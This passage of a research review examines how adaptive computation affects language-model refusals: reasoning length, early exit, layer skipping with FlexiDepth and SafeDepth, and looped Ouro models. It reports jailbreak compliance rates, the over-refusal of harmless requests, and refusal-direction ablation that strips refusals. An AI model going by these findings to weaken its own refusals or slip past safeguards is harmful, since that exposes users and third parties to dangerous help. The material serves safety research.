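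Adding harmless requests to the training data removes this shortcut, since a refusal or blank answer to an ordinary instruction scores poorly. Training then favors continued reasoning on those requests, and because the same weights produce all of the model's traces, the effect carries over to harmful ones. Traces became longer as Kim and colleagues increased the share of harmless requests. The length of a trace on a dangerous request therefore depends partly on the rest of the training data, so it is an unreliable measure of how difficult the request is for the model.

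### What the results from TARS show

TARS balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless requests better than the alternatives that Kim and colleagues trained from similar starting points. A model trained by reinforcement learning without writing reasoning traces did better than one that learned to reason only by imitating examples, and combining reinforcement learning with reasoning worked best.

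Wei and colleagues later applied TARS to the larger Qwen3-8B, using their own training requests. Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 62.3% to 35.3%. The model also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to resemble harmful ones, with the rate falling from 99.2% to 92.0%. The safety benefit thus extends beyond the original small model, but they did not report how TARS changed the length of the model's reasoning traces.

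The evidence that TARS adapts its thinking comes from the version trained on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. Kim and colleagues tested this version on Sorry-Bench, which sorts harmful requests into four broad categories, including the hate speech and advice requests discussed earlier.

| Category | Average trace (tokens) | Average answer (tokens) | Trace ÷ answer |
|---|---|---|---|
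| Hate speech | 290 | 165 | 1.75 |
| Help with crimes or civil wrongs | 306 | 249 | 1.23 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 | 1.17 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 | 0.75 |

The traces are shortest where the harm is clearest, as expected from the argument from uncertainty. In one example, the model refused a hate speech request in a 245-token response. It used 593 tokens for a question about removing a driver-assistance system from a car, and considered the law, the need for a mechanic and the legitimate reasons an owner might have.

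The earlier doubt about answer length applies to all four categories, whose average trace and answer lengths have a correlation of 0.98. Four averages aren't enough to tell whether models write longer traces because they are uncertain or because they have more to write. Refusal rates for each category would help, but Kim and colleagues report only the lengths.

Sorry-Bench also has no harmless requests, so the table provides no baseline. A harmless question about car repairs might produce a trace of 457 tokens too. The table doesn't include results for the same model before reinforcement learning, so the differences between categories could already have existed then, perhaps learned from R1's examples. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B in the study by Wei and colleagues also wrote traces of very different lengths for different harmful requests.

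Another result gives reason to doubt that longer thinking explains all of the safety gain. Kim and colleagues compared the models' internal states for attack prompts and for harmless requests that look suspicious. Models trained with TARS separated the two groups more clearly than models trained with the other methods, and the difference was present before the model began writing its trace. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of the request.

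### A comparison that would settle the question

A better test would use groups of requests on the same subject that call for answers of similar length. For example, a question about a pesticide could come from someone who says they want to poison a neighbour, someone who gives no reason, or a farmer asking about safe storage. To test the rival arguments about danger and uncertainty, researchers would use many such groups and vary how much damage a wrong decision could do separately from how clear the right one is.

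Researchers could sample many responses to each request, count only the tokens in the reasoning trace, and record whether the model refused or helped. Comparing refusals with refusals and full answers with full answers would then remove most of the effect of planning a long answer. Sorting the trace into safety reasoning and work on the task, as Wei and colleagues did, would remove more of it. Reporting medians alongside averages would also help, because a few very long traces can raise an average considerably.

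Comparing only responses with the same outcome can also mislead. The harmless requests a model refuses usually look suspicious, and when it helps with a harmful request, it may have missed the danger. A comparison limited to refusals would therefore set obviously harmful requests against unusually confusing harmless ones. The most useful requests are those that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Because the wording is identical, the request can't explain any difference in trace length between the two outcomes, so that difference gives an estimate of how much the outcome itself matters.

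Another option is to have the model say in one word whether it would help. Davidson's experiment with pairs of social media posts controlled answer length in a similar way. But a model may reason differently when it doesn't have to write a full answer.

Of the comparisons above, AgentHarm is closest to this design because its tasks come in matched pairs and the token counts separate reasoning from the rest of the turn. Researchers could improve on it by comparing only the opening turn of each task and reporting refusals separately.

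### Asking a model to think less or more

Even a well-matched comparison would show only how long models reason by default. To test whether reasoning length changes the decision, researchers have to set the length themselves, and requesting a particular length in the prompt is a poor way to do that. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning within a given number of tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

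| Thinking tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B used 69% more than the smallest budget and 28% less than the largest. Both models wrote more when Verma allowed more, but a fourfold increase in the budget lengthened the traces by only 70% in the smaller model and 42% in the larger one. Accuracy did not clearly change in either model.

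These figures come from mathematics problems, which involve no decision about whether to help, so they may not carry over to dangerous requests. But if safety researchers define "short" and "long" thinking by the budget in the prompt, they could be comparing traces of fairly similar length and might wrongly conclude that thinking makes no difference. They need to report the number of tokens the model actually used.

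A hard limit on the whole response causes a different error. In another of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for its trace and answer together. The trace used all of them, so the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. A response to a harmful request that is cut off this way might count as safe only because it contains no answer. Budget forcing avoids this problem because it limits only the trace.

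## Early exit and layer skipping

A model can also save computation by running fewer layers for each token. In the best-controlled tests, skipping layers made one chat model give harmful answers to disguised requests several times as often, but its scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed little. The damage depends on how many layers the model skips, which ones, and when.

### How a model exits early: CALM

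The early-exit method of Schuster and colleagues, called CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), repeats the same check after each layer:

1. The software converts the internal state at that layer into probabilities for the next token, as it normally would after the last layer.
2. It calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs its most likely token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it runs the next layer and the software checks again.

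The most effective score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Suppose an eight-layer model has an exit threshold of 0.8. After layer 1, its top two tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, a gap of 0.15, so it continues. After layer 2, the gap is 0.55, so it continues again. After layer 3, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.04, a gap of 0.88, so the model outputs the top token and skips the remaining five layers.

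Schuster and colleagues also tried two scores that take less computation. One measures how similar the internal state is to the state one layer earlier, since a state that has stopped changing may not need more layers. The other comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's.

When a token stops early, later tokens lack some of the states they need. Layer 6 normally uses the layer-5 states of all earlier tokens, but a token that stopped at layer 3 has no layer-5 state. CALM copies the layer-3 state to the layers above, which reduced quality only slightly. With an ideal rule that stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's, an eight-layer model used an average of 1.53 layers per token to summarise news articles, and its score against reference summaries fell from 38.32 to 38.24.

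Errors in the first words of an answer matter most, because the rest of the answer builds on them. CALM can therefore use a threshold that falls as the answer gets longer, for example from 0.82 to about 0.72. The higher threshold at the start might also protect refusals, which usually begin in the first few words, but Schuster and colleagues did not test refusals.

### How a router skips layers for single tokens

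In layer skipping, a small trained network called a router chooses which layers to leave out. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (2026) distinguishes routers that choose for a whole prompt or sequence from routers that choose separately for each token.

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, introduced FlexiDepth, a router that chooses which layers to run for each token. They added it to the last 16 of the 32 layers in Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At each of these layers, the router converts the token's internal state into a gate score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the layer runs. If not, a much smaller network called an adapter produces a substitute for the layer's output.

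When a token skips a layer in FlexiDepth, the layer still calculates the token's keys and values, which the model uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. FlexiDepth kept only 84% of the original model's benchmark performance without this step, and 28% without adapters.

Luo and colleagues left the original model's weights unchanged and trained only the routers and adapters, on a general collection of dialogues called Tulu-v2. Training minimised the following quantity, in which "layers used" is the sum of a token's gate scores:

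total loss = next-token prediction error + α × average of (layers used)²

The number α sets how heavily computation is penalised, and squaring makes the penalty rise fastest for tokens that already use many layers. Versions of FlexiDepth that skipped eight layers kept 100.7% of the original benchmark performance on average. In a separate test of layer use, the model ran an average of 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph, 29 to summarise it and 30 to continue it.

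Those differences suggest that the router responds to difficulty, but not all routers do. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024), routers that received the same fixed input for every token performed about as well as routers that received the token's internal state. The routers had mostly learned which layers to skip regardless of how easy the token was.

Running fewer layers doesn't always save time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) measured a version of FlexiDepth that ran 89% of its layers and found it 1.9% slower per token than the same model with every layer running, because choosing which layers to run took more time than skipping layers saved.

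Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) also built *DiffSkip*, in which the router skips only the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. Attention, which brings in information from other tokens, always runs. *DiffSkip* penalizes computation more for tokens that are easy to predict. A stock refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the router would tend to spend little computation on it.

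### Why these rules take no account of harm

CALM's classifier is trained to predict only whether each layer's top token matches the final layer's. A mismatch that changes "large" to "big" therefore counts the same as one that changes a refusal into the first word of harmful instructions. The training losses of FlexiDepth and DiffSkip combine prediction error with a penalty on computation, and neither term measures harm.

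These rules can still protect refusals indirectly, because a faster model that matches the full model's words will also refuse when the full model does. CALM's statistical guarantee also covers whole answers. The difference from the full model's answer, scored from 0 to 1, should average below a tolerance such as 0.1.

But the average difference can stay small even if early exit fails completely on a rare kind of request. Suppose 1% of the requests used to set the threshold are harmful, and the full model refuses all of them. If early exit made it comply with all of them, the average difference would rise by at most 0.01, a tenth of the tolerance. If the set contained only news articles and sentences to translate, the failure would not affect the average.

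Early exit can closely match the full model on single tokens and still cause serious errors, because a few wrong digits can ruin a calculation. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested early exit on 60 arithmetic problems that each of three models answered correctly with all its layers. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable choices, which together covered 90% of the probability. In the setting that scored best on this measure, the models got only 10 to 28 of the 60 problems right. Small errors may also matter for refusals, because the first few words of a response can decide whether a model refuses.

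An operator could include harm in the early-exit rule. CALM's second type of guarantee works with any bounded measure of risk, so harmful answers could count as errors if the calibration set included enough harmful requests.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, applied a similar approach to misleading context, such as worked examples with wrong labels. They defined risk as the model's error with the context minus the full model's error without it. If no layer is confident enough, the system ignores the context and uses the full model's answer to the question alone. Early exit often improved accuracy when the context was misleading, because the model tended to adopt the wrong pattern in its later layers. Running fewer layers can therefore make a model more reliable if the stopping rule measures the relevant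 damage, although this experiment did not involve refusals.

### What happened to refusals

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared four adaptive systems with the models they were built on. Two skip layers, while ARM and Plan-and-Budget change how much reasoning the model writes. A guard model classified each response as harmful or harmless.

| System | Reference model | Test | Harmful responses: reference | Harmful responses: adaptive |
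|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiDepth | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% |
| DiffSkip | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 31.25% |
| ARM | Qwen2.5-Base-3B | StrongReject | 38.7% | 89.8% |
| Plan-and-Budget | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | 1.6% | 21.3% |

The WildJailbreak percentages correspond to 8, 40 and 30 harmful responses out of 96. Differences this large from the reference model are unlikely to be due to chance. DiffSkip's result is harder to interpret because 92% of its responses got stuck in repetition.

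The rate of harmful responses rose much more for disguised requests. On plain HarmBench requests, it rose from 3.77% for the full Llama model to 11.95% for FlexiDepth. On HarmBench requests with human-written jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, it rose from 9.00% to 55.44%. On StrongReject, it rose only from 0.32% to 1.60%. This fits the argument from uncertainty, since losing computation increased harmful responses most where the right decision was harder to reach.

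That pattern may not hold for every model. Li and Harris also tested Router-Tuning, another method for skipping parts of a model, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the version that skips whole layers, the share of harmful responses on StrongReject rose from 1.92% to 69.01%.

FlexiDepth's result on WildJailbreak partly reflects a general shift towards helping. FlexiDepth refused 5.47% of the harmless requests in that collection, while the full model refused 21.88%. On XSTest, however, it refused 12.0% of harmless requests, up from 4.4% for the full model, which suggests that it had become worse at telling harmful and harmless requests apart.

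FlexiDepth also used 78% more computation per response on WildJailbreak than the full model. It ran fewer layers per token but wrote an average of 358 tokens, compared with the full model's 123, partly because a harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal.

### Whether training explains the results

FlexiDepth and DiffSkip leave the original model's weights unchanged, so further training can't have erased its ability to refuse. But both train their routers and adapters on general dialogues, and an adapter might be a poor substitute for a layer on harmful requests. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of skipping layers and using these adapters.

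Training is a much bigger problem for the ARM comparison. In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose between a direct answer, a short chain of thought, computer code and a long chain of thought. They first trained a base model, which has no safety fine-tuning, on 10,800 questions with example solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on 19,800 mathematics and commonsense questions, rewarding correct answers and temporarily adding a bonus for less common formats.

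All of this training taught the model to answer questions, not to refuse them. A base model may also help less with harmful requests because it follows instructions poorly. The rise from 38.7% to 89.8% could therefore come from ordinary fine-tuning, whether or not the model adapts its reasoning. Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same questions without the bonus for less common formats, and these would be a fairer comparison.

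*Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) requires no further training. A small model divides a request into sub-questions, estimates their difficulty and gives each a token budget, often with more for the early ones. The main model then answers with this plan in its prompt. A plan written by another model could make a harmful request look like a routine task, or encourage the main model to complete it.

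Researchers could separate these effects by giving the main model the same plan without token budgets, as Lin and colleagues did in their tests on mathematics, instruction following and travel planning. The rise from 1.6% to 21.3% shows that the whole system is less safe than the model alone, but it doesn't show that adapting the budget is the cause.

### Restoring layers while the model reads or writes

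A model processes the whole request, a stage called prefill, before it writes its answer. Li and Harris made the same FlexiDepth model run the layers it would otherwise have skipped during prefill, while writing the answer, or both.

| Layers restored | Harmful responses: WildJailbreak | Harmful responses: HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
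| While reading the request | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring all the layers lowered the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak to about the full model's 8.33%. This is strong evidence that the skipped layers and their substitutes caused the original increase.

Most of the improvement came from restoring layers during reading, probably because every token of the answer draws on the stored keys and values of the request, so an error made while reading can affect the whole answer. But restoring layers only during reading more than doubled refusals of harmless XSTest requests. Restoring them during writing as well brought the refusal rate back down to 7.2%, so reading and writing seem to work best when both run in full.

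The effect of restoring layers only during writing is less certain. The three restored rates on WildJailbreak aren't possible results for 96 requests, so the 41.67% baseline must come from a different number of requests than they do. This difference could explain some or all of the fall to 36.4%, but it matters little for the fall to 9.6%.

### Why the number of layers is not enough

Li and Harris next restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to 32. With no layers restored, 50.0% of responses in this test were harmful. Restoring layer 18 or 20 during reading reduced this to 21.9%, but restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only during writing also had no effect.

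The exact ranking of the layers is uncertain. These percentages would fit a sample of just 32 requests, in which 50.0% and 46.9% differ by one response. Some restored layers also add more computation than others, because restoring a layer affects only the tokens that would have skipped it. In the original FlexiDepth tests, most tokens already ran the final layers, which may be why restoring layer 32 changed nothing.

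The amount of computation can't explain all the results. Running more layers while generating a response increased the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 11.9% to 13.2%. In other cases, skipping a layer made the response safer. But Azizi and colleagues found that safety can weaken when a recurrent-depth model runs fewer loops.

### Recognising harm and then refusing

Skipping layers could prevent a model from recognising a harmful request, or from acting on that recognition. To test the first possibility, Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer on the internal state of the request's last token. At layer 16, the probe separated new harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. FlexiDepth always runs its first 16 layers, so skipping can't have damaged the information available at that point.

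Of 200 harmful requests, 62 received harmful answers even though the probe at layer 20 had classified the requests as harmful. To test what determines whether the model gives a harmful answer, Li and Harris also either ran or skipped a single later layer while the model processed the request.

In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a disaster when layer 21 ran, but wrote it when it skipped that layer. In another, it refused to write an exposé based on unverified claims when layer 20 ran, but agreed when it skipped that layer. The probe at layer 16 had strongly identified both requests as harmful.

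Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into harmful help in six combinations of request and layer, and left 170 other refusals in place. Running a layer that had been skipped turned harmful help into a refusal once. Later layers can therefore determine whether a model refuses, but most refusals don't depend on a single layer. FlexiDepth's much larger loss of safety probably comes from skipping several layers at once.

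Li and Harris also changed the model's internal state directly. They asked for a tutorial on repairing security flaws, but replaced the last token's state at layer 16 with the state from a request about exploiting such flaws. The model first wrote that it couldn't provide tutorials, then discussed repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this opening. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model's tendency to refuse can change while its interpretation of the task stays the same.

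### Training a router on complete responses

Li and Harris's SafeDepth also keeps the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged and uses a router and adapters. The router can skip any of the 32 layers. It takes as input the token's internal state, the layer number and whether the model is reading or writing.

The adapters first learn to imitate the output of the layers they replace. The router and adapters then train together on Tulu-v2 to predict the next token, match the full model's probabilities and use less computation. At this stage, the system still gave harmful responses to 46.8% of WildJailbreak requests. Training it to match the full model's next-token predictions had not preserved the full model's refusals.

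The next stage trains the router on the safety of complete responses. When a response is harmful, the training procedure searches for the choices that caused it:

1. It reverses the decision to run or skip one layer for every token in the request, then generates a new response.
2. If the new response is safe, it goes back to the original choices and tries reversing the decision for one token at a time at that layer.
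3. If no single change works, it tries a limited number of combinations.
4. It keeps a change only if the response is safe, complete and coherent.

After each change, the router recomputes all its later choices because the internal states it receives have changed. Harmless requests and mathematics problems serve as checks against the router learning to refuse everything.

The router then learns to give successful changes higher scores than the other changes tried. For each request, the main part of the loss is:

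loss = −ln(sum of eˢ for successful changes ÷ sum of eˢ for all changes tried)

Here s is the router's score for a change. If the procedure tries four changes with equal scores and one succeeds, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising the successful change's score by 2 reduces the loss to about 0.34. The search happens only during training, so the finished system needs no safety judge or second attempt when it answers a user.

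| Test | Full Llama | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful responses** | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 31.25% | 30.21% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 45.56% | 25.25% |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 34.50% | 21.00% |
| StrongReject | 0.32% | 1.60% | 2.24% | 0.92% |
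| **Refusals of harmless requests** | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 21.88% | 5.47% | 7.81% | 8.59% |
| XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

SafeDepth gave fewer harmful responses than FlexiDepth on all five tests and refused fewer harmless XSTest requests. SafeDepth's router was trained on separate WildJailbreak examples, so the improvements on the other tests are better evidence that its safety training generalises. On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth and DiffSkip differed by only one harmful response out of 96, though SafeDepth's responses rarely got stuck in repetition.

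SafeDepth remains much less safe than the full model on disguised requests. It gave 29 harmful responses on WildJailbreak, compared with the full model's 8, and more than four times as many as the full model on the JailbreakBench attacks. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 66.95% to 58.79%.

On mathematics problems, SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model, but its accuracy fell from 70.36% to 66.64%. On WildJailbreak, it used 35% more computation than the full model because its responses were longer. (In a separate measurement on 96 requests in the same study, SafeDepth used about as much computation as the full model.) Running every layer on the WildJailbreak requests was safer and used no more computation.

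An operator could therefore try skipping layers only for requests that look harmless. In a system like FlexiDepth, a probe at layer 16 could classify requests before any skipping begins. Li and Harris did not test this design, and it would still skip layers on harmful requests that the probe misclassifies as harmless.

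## Models that repeat their layers

Recurrent-depth models allow a cleaner test of reduced computation than the layer-skipping systems, because an operator can run fewer loops without changing any weights or adding adapters. Running fewer loops usually made these models less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes at settings where they still solved most math problems. Their built-in rule for stopping early gave harmful requests almost no extra loops.

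### Ouro and Huginn-0125

A recurrent-depth model updates its internal state by the same rule at every loop:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here x is the input text, h(k) is the internal state after k loops, and f is the repeated block. Because every loop uses the same weights, the operator can choose the number of loops when the model runs.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of open models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller size has 24 layers and the larger 48, and both run the whole stack four times. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in reasoning. During training, the prediction after every loop counts towards the loss, so the model also learns to predict text after fewer than four loops.

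*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats only its middle section. Two layers process the input, four layers repeat, and two more produce the output. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training and averaged about 32.

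### How Azizi and colleagues measured refusals

Azizi and colleagues tested both families on 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Half of the harmless requests were on the same topics as harmful ones, and the other half came from XSTest, so a model couldn't get a high refusal gap just by refusing certain topics.

Their filter for broken text removed an answer if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. It kept at least 92% of answers at full depth. After one loop, it kept only 38% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful requests, so the one-loop results for that model are less certain.

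Azizi and colleagues measured the effect in four ways:

1. The model wrote an answer normally, up to a token limit.
2. The software cut off the model's thinking and made it answer, so that every response contained an answer.
3. The software shortened all the answers to a request to the length of the shortest one, so that length could not explain the differences.
4. The model wrote nothing. The researchers compared the probability it gave to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability it gave to a fixed refusal.

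With two or more loops, the first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other. The fourth also found an effect in Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, but not in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence for 77.0% of harmful requests after one loop and 40.5% at full depth. For harmless requests, the share barely changed, from 76.0% to 78.0%.

### What happened with fewer loops

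These results come from the first method, after filtering. The mathematics scores are for 120 problems from GSM8K.

| Model | Loops | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 78.3% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 0.737 |
| | 2 | 70.0% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 |
| | 1 | 43.3% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.827 |
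| | 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 |
| | 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 17.3% | 0.133 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 0.834 |
| | 2 | 78.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 0.801 |
| | 1 | 51.7% | 34.4% | 13.3% | 0.463 |

With two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its mathematics accuracy, but its harmful compliance rose more than fivefold. The contrast is smaller when measured by the refusal gap, since the model kept 78% of its full-depth gap. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking lost little of its ability at either mathematics or refusal with two loops. Its harmful compliance rose sharply at one loop, where 96% of its answers to harmful requests still passed the filter.

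At one loop, all three models kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their mathematics accuracy. The difference was statistically clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which kept 16% of its gap and 40% of its accuracy.

As released, Huginn-0125 helped with 45.5% of harmful requests even at 32 loops, so it had little safety to lose. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it standard safety training, which reduced that rate to 3.1%. With four loops, the trained model helped with 19.4%.

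### A second group's results

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the base versions of Ouro on four collections of harmful requests. These are the shares of responses that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model and requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
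| Ouro-1.4B, adversarial | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, adversarial | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain requests, full depth was safer than one loop for both models, but the larger model was safest at two loops. On adversarial requests, both models gave the fewest harmful responses at one loop, possibly because a one-loop model often writes too poorly to give harmful help.

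Azizi and colleagues found a different pattern with adversarial wording. The most effective wording they tried raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's harmful compliance to 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop. They used the same wordings at every loop count, while Wang and colleagues searched for wordings that worked at each count. The two groups also tested different versions of the larger model. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

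Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, had found a steadier trend on 330 harmful requests. Both sizes of the model became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though performance on ordinary benchmarks generally declined after four. More loops therefore seem to help with plain harmful requests, but they don't reliably protect against adversarial ones.

All of these models have at most 3.5 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether much larger ones would behave the same way. None of Ouro's published training stages is dedicated to safety, so its refusals may be more fragile than those of commercial models. The exit-rule, oracle and refusal-direction results below come from one research group.

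### Whether the exit rule favours harmful requests

Ouro can choose its own number of loops with a small network called an exit gate. After each loop, the gate estimates the probability λ that the model should stop there. The software combines these estimates into a cumulative probability of stopping:

probability of stopping by loop n = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

The model stops when the cumulative probability reaches a threshold the operator chooses. If λ is 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, the model stops after two loops.

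In the last stage of the gate's training, Zhu and colleagues taught it to continue when another loop improves the prediction of the next token. The target probability of continuing is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (I − 0.005)))

Here, I is the reduction in prediction error from the latest loop. A reduction of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no reduction gives 0.44. As in CALM and FlexiDepth, the training signal does not measure harm.

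A gate trained on prediction error can still respond to difficulty. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions, and the gates tended to exit later on expressions with more operations. They also compared Ouro's gate with simple rules, such as exiting when the model is confident or when its internal state stops changing. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven. The gate therefore seems to add little to the signals already present in the model's predictions and internal states.

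To test whether the gate gives harmful requests more computation, Azizi and colleagues ran three Ouro models at several thresholds and compared the average number of loops for harmful and harmless requests. At the lowest threshold, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.058 loops in any model, less than 2% of full depth. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking sometimes used slightly fewer loops on harmful requests.

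These results are evidence against the idea that models spend more computation on dangerous requests. They are weaker evidence on whether models spend more on uncertain requests, because many of the harmless requests resembled harmful ones and may have been just as hard to judge. A gate that gave extra loops to confusing requests of both kinds could produce the same averages.

The base Ouro-1.4B may show something like this. At the lowest threshold, its gate used 46% of the full computation but kept a refusal gap of 0.703, close to the full-depth gap of 0.712. These figures are from before filtering. With the same computation, a fixed number of loops would have given a gap of about 0.466. The gate may have given extra loops to the requests or tokens that most needed them, even though it did not give harmful requests more loops on average. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as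 well as a fixed number of loops. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the exit rule does not repair the loss of safety, but the base model's result weakens that conclusion.

Their test also left out Huginn-0125. Geiping and colleagues set that model to stop looping once another loop barely changed its predictions. On average, it ran 3.5 more loops for exam questions about moral scenarios than for those about high school mathematics. With such a rule, the number of loops can therefore depend on the kind of question, but these questions did not require the model to decide whether to refuse.

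### Two oracle experiments

If the gate does not find the right number of loops, a better rule might. To estimate how much such a rule could gain, Azizi and colleagues used two oracles, which are simulated rules with information that a real system would not have.

The first oracle used each request's label (harmful or harmless) and the model's response to it at every loop count. It chose a loop count for each request separately to maximize correct decisions within an average budget. The second oracle used only the label and had to choose one loop count for all harmful requests and one for all harmless ones. The table gives the refusal gaps for Ouro-1.4B before filtering.

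| Average loops allowed | Same rule for every request | Oracle that knows the label | Oracle that knows the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.434 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.896 |

The first column allows a mix of two loop counts when the budget falls between them. Knowing whether a request was harmful rarely helped much. At some other budgets, the label oracle did slightly worse than this mix because it could not split requests of the same kind between two loop counts.

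Labeling a request as harmful is not enough to decide how many loops it should get. Suppose the model refuses five harmful requests after one loop but needs three loops to refuse another five, and the budget averages two loops per request. If every request gets two loops, the model refuses only the first five. Giving one loop to the first five and three to the others would let it refuse all ten within the same budget, but the label doesn't show which requests need three loops because all ten have the same one.

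The outcome oracle reached its highest gap with an average of 1.52 loops, and that gap was larger than the model's own at the full four loops. So on some requests, the model decided correctly with fewer loops but incorrectly with all four.

Part of this gain could be luck, because the oracle picks the best of four responses after seeing them all. A model that decided whether to refuse by tossing a coin at each of the four loop counts would refuse a harmful request at least once with probability 15/16, and a harmless one every time with probability 1/16. The oracle would give this model a refusal gap of 0.875, even though the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Real responses at different loop counts are not independent coin tosses, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain a real rule for choosing the loop count could achieve.

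The label oracle also has limited practical use, because an operator who knew for certain that a request was harmful could refuse it without running the model.

### Why recognising harm was not enough

Azizi and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal state after each loop and found that the probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests very early. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUROC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. The information was therefore present when the one-loop model complied with harmful requests.

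They also computed a refusal direction after each loop. In the smaller models, the direction after one loop differed considerably from the full-depth direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B and 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The similarity was 0.842 in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which also kept the largest share of its refusal gap at one loop. This fits the explanation that the signal for refusal takes several loops to reach its final form, though three models are too few to establish the pattern.

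Changing the internal state gave more direct evidence. Removing the refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13% and its refusal gap from 0.800 to 0.080. The effect was weaker in the Thinking models, as in the earlier work on reasoning models. Refusals fell from 98% to 75% in the smaller Thinking model and from 95% to 89% in the larger one.

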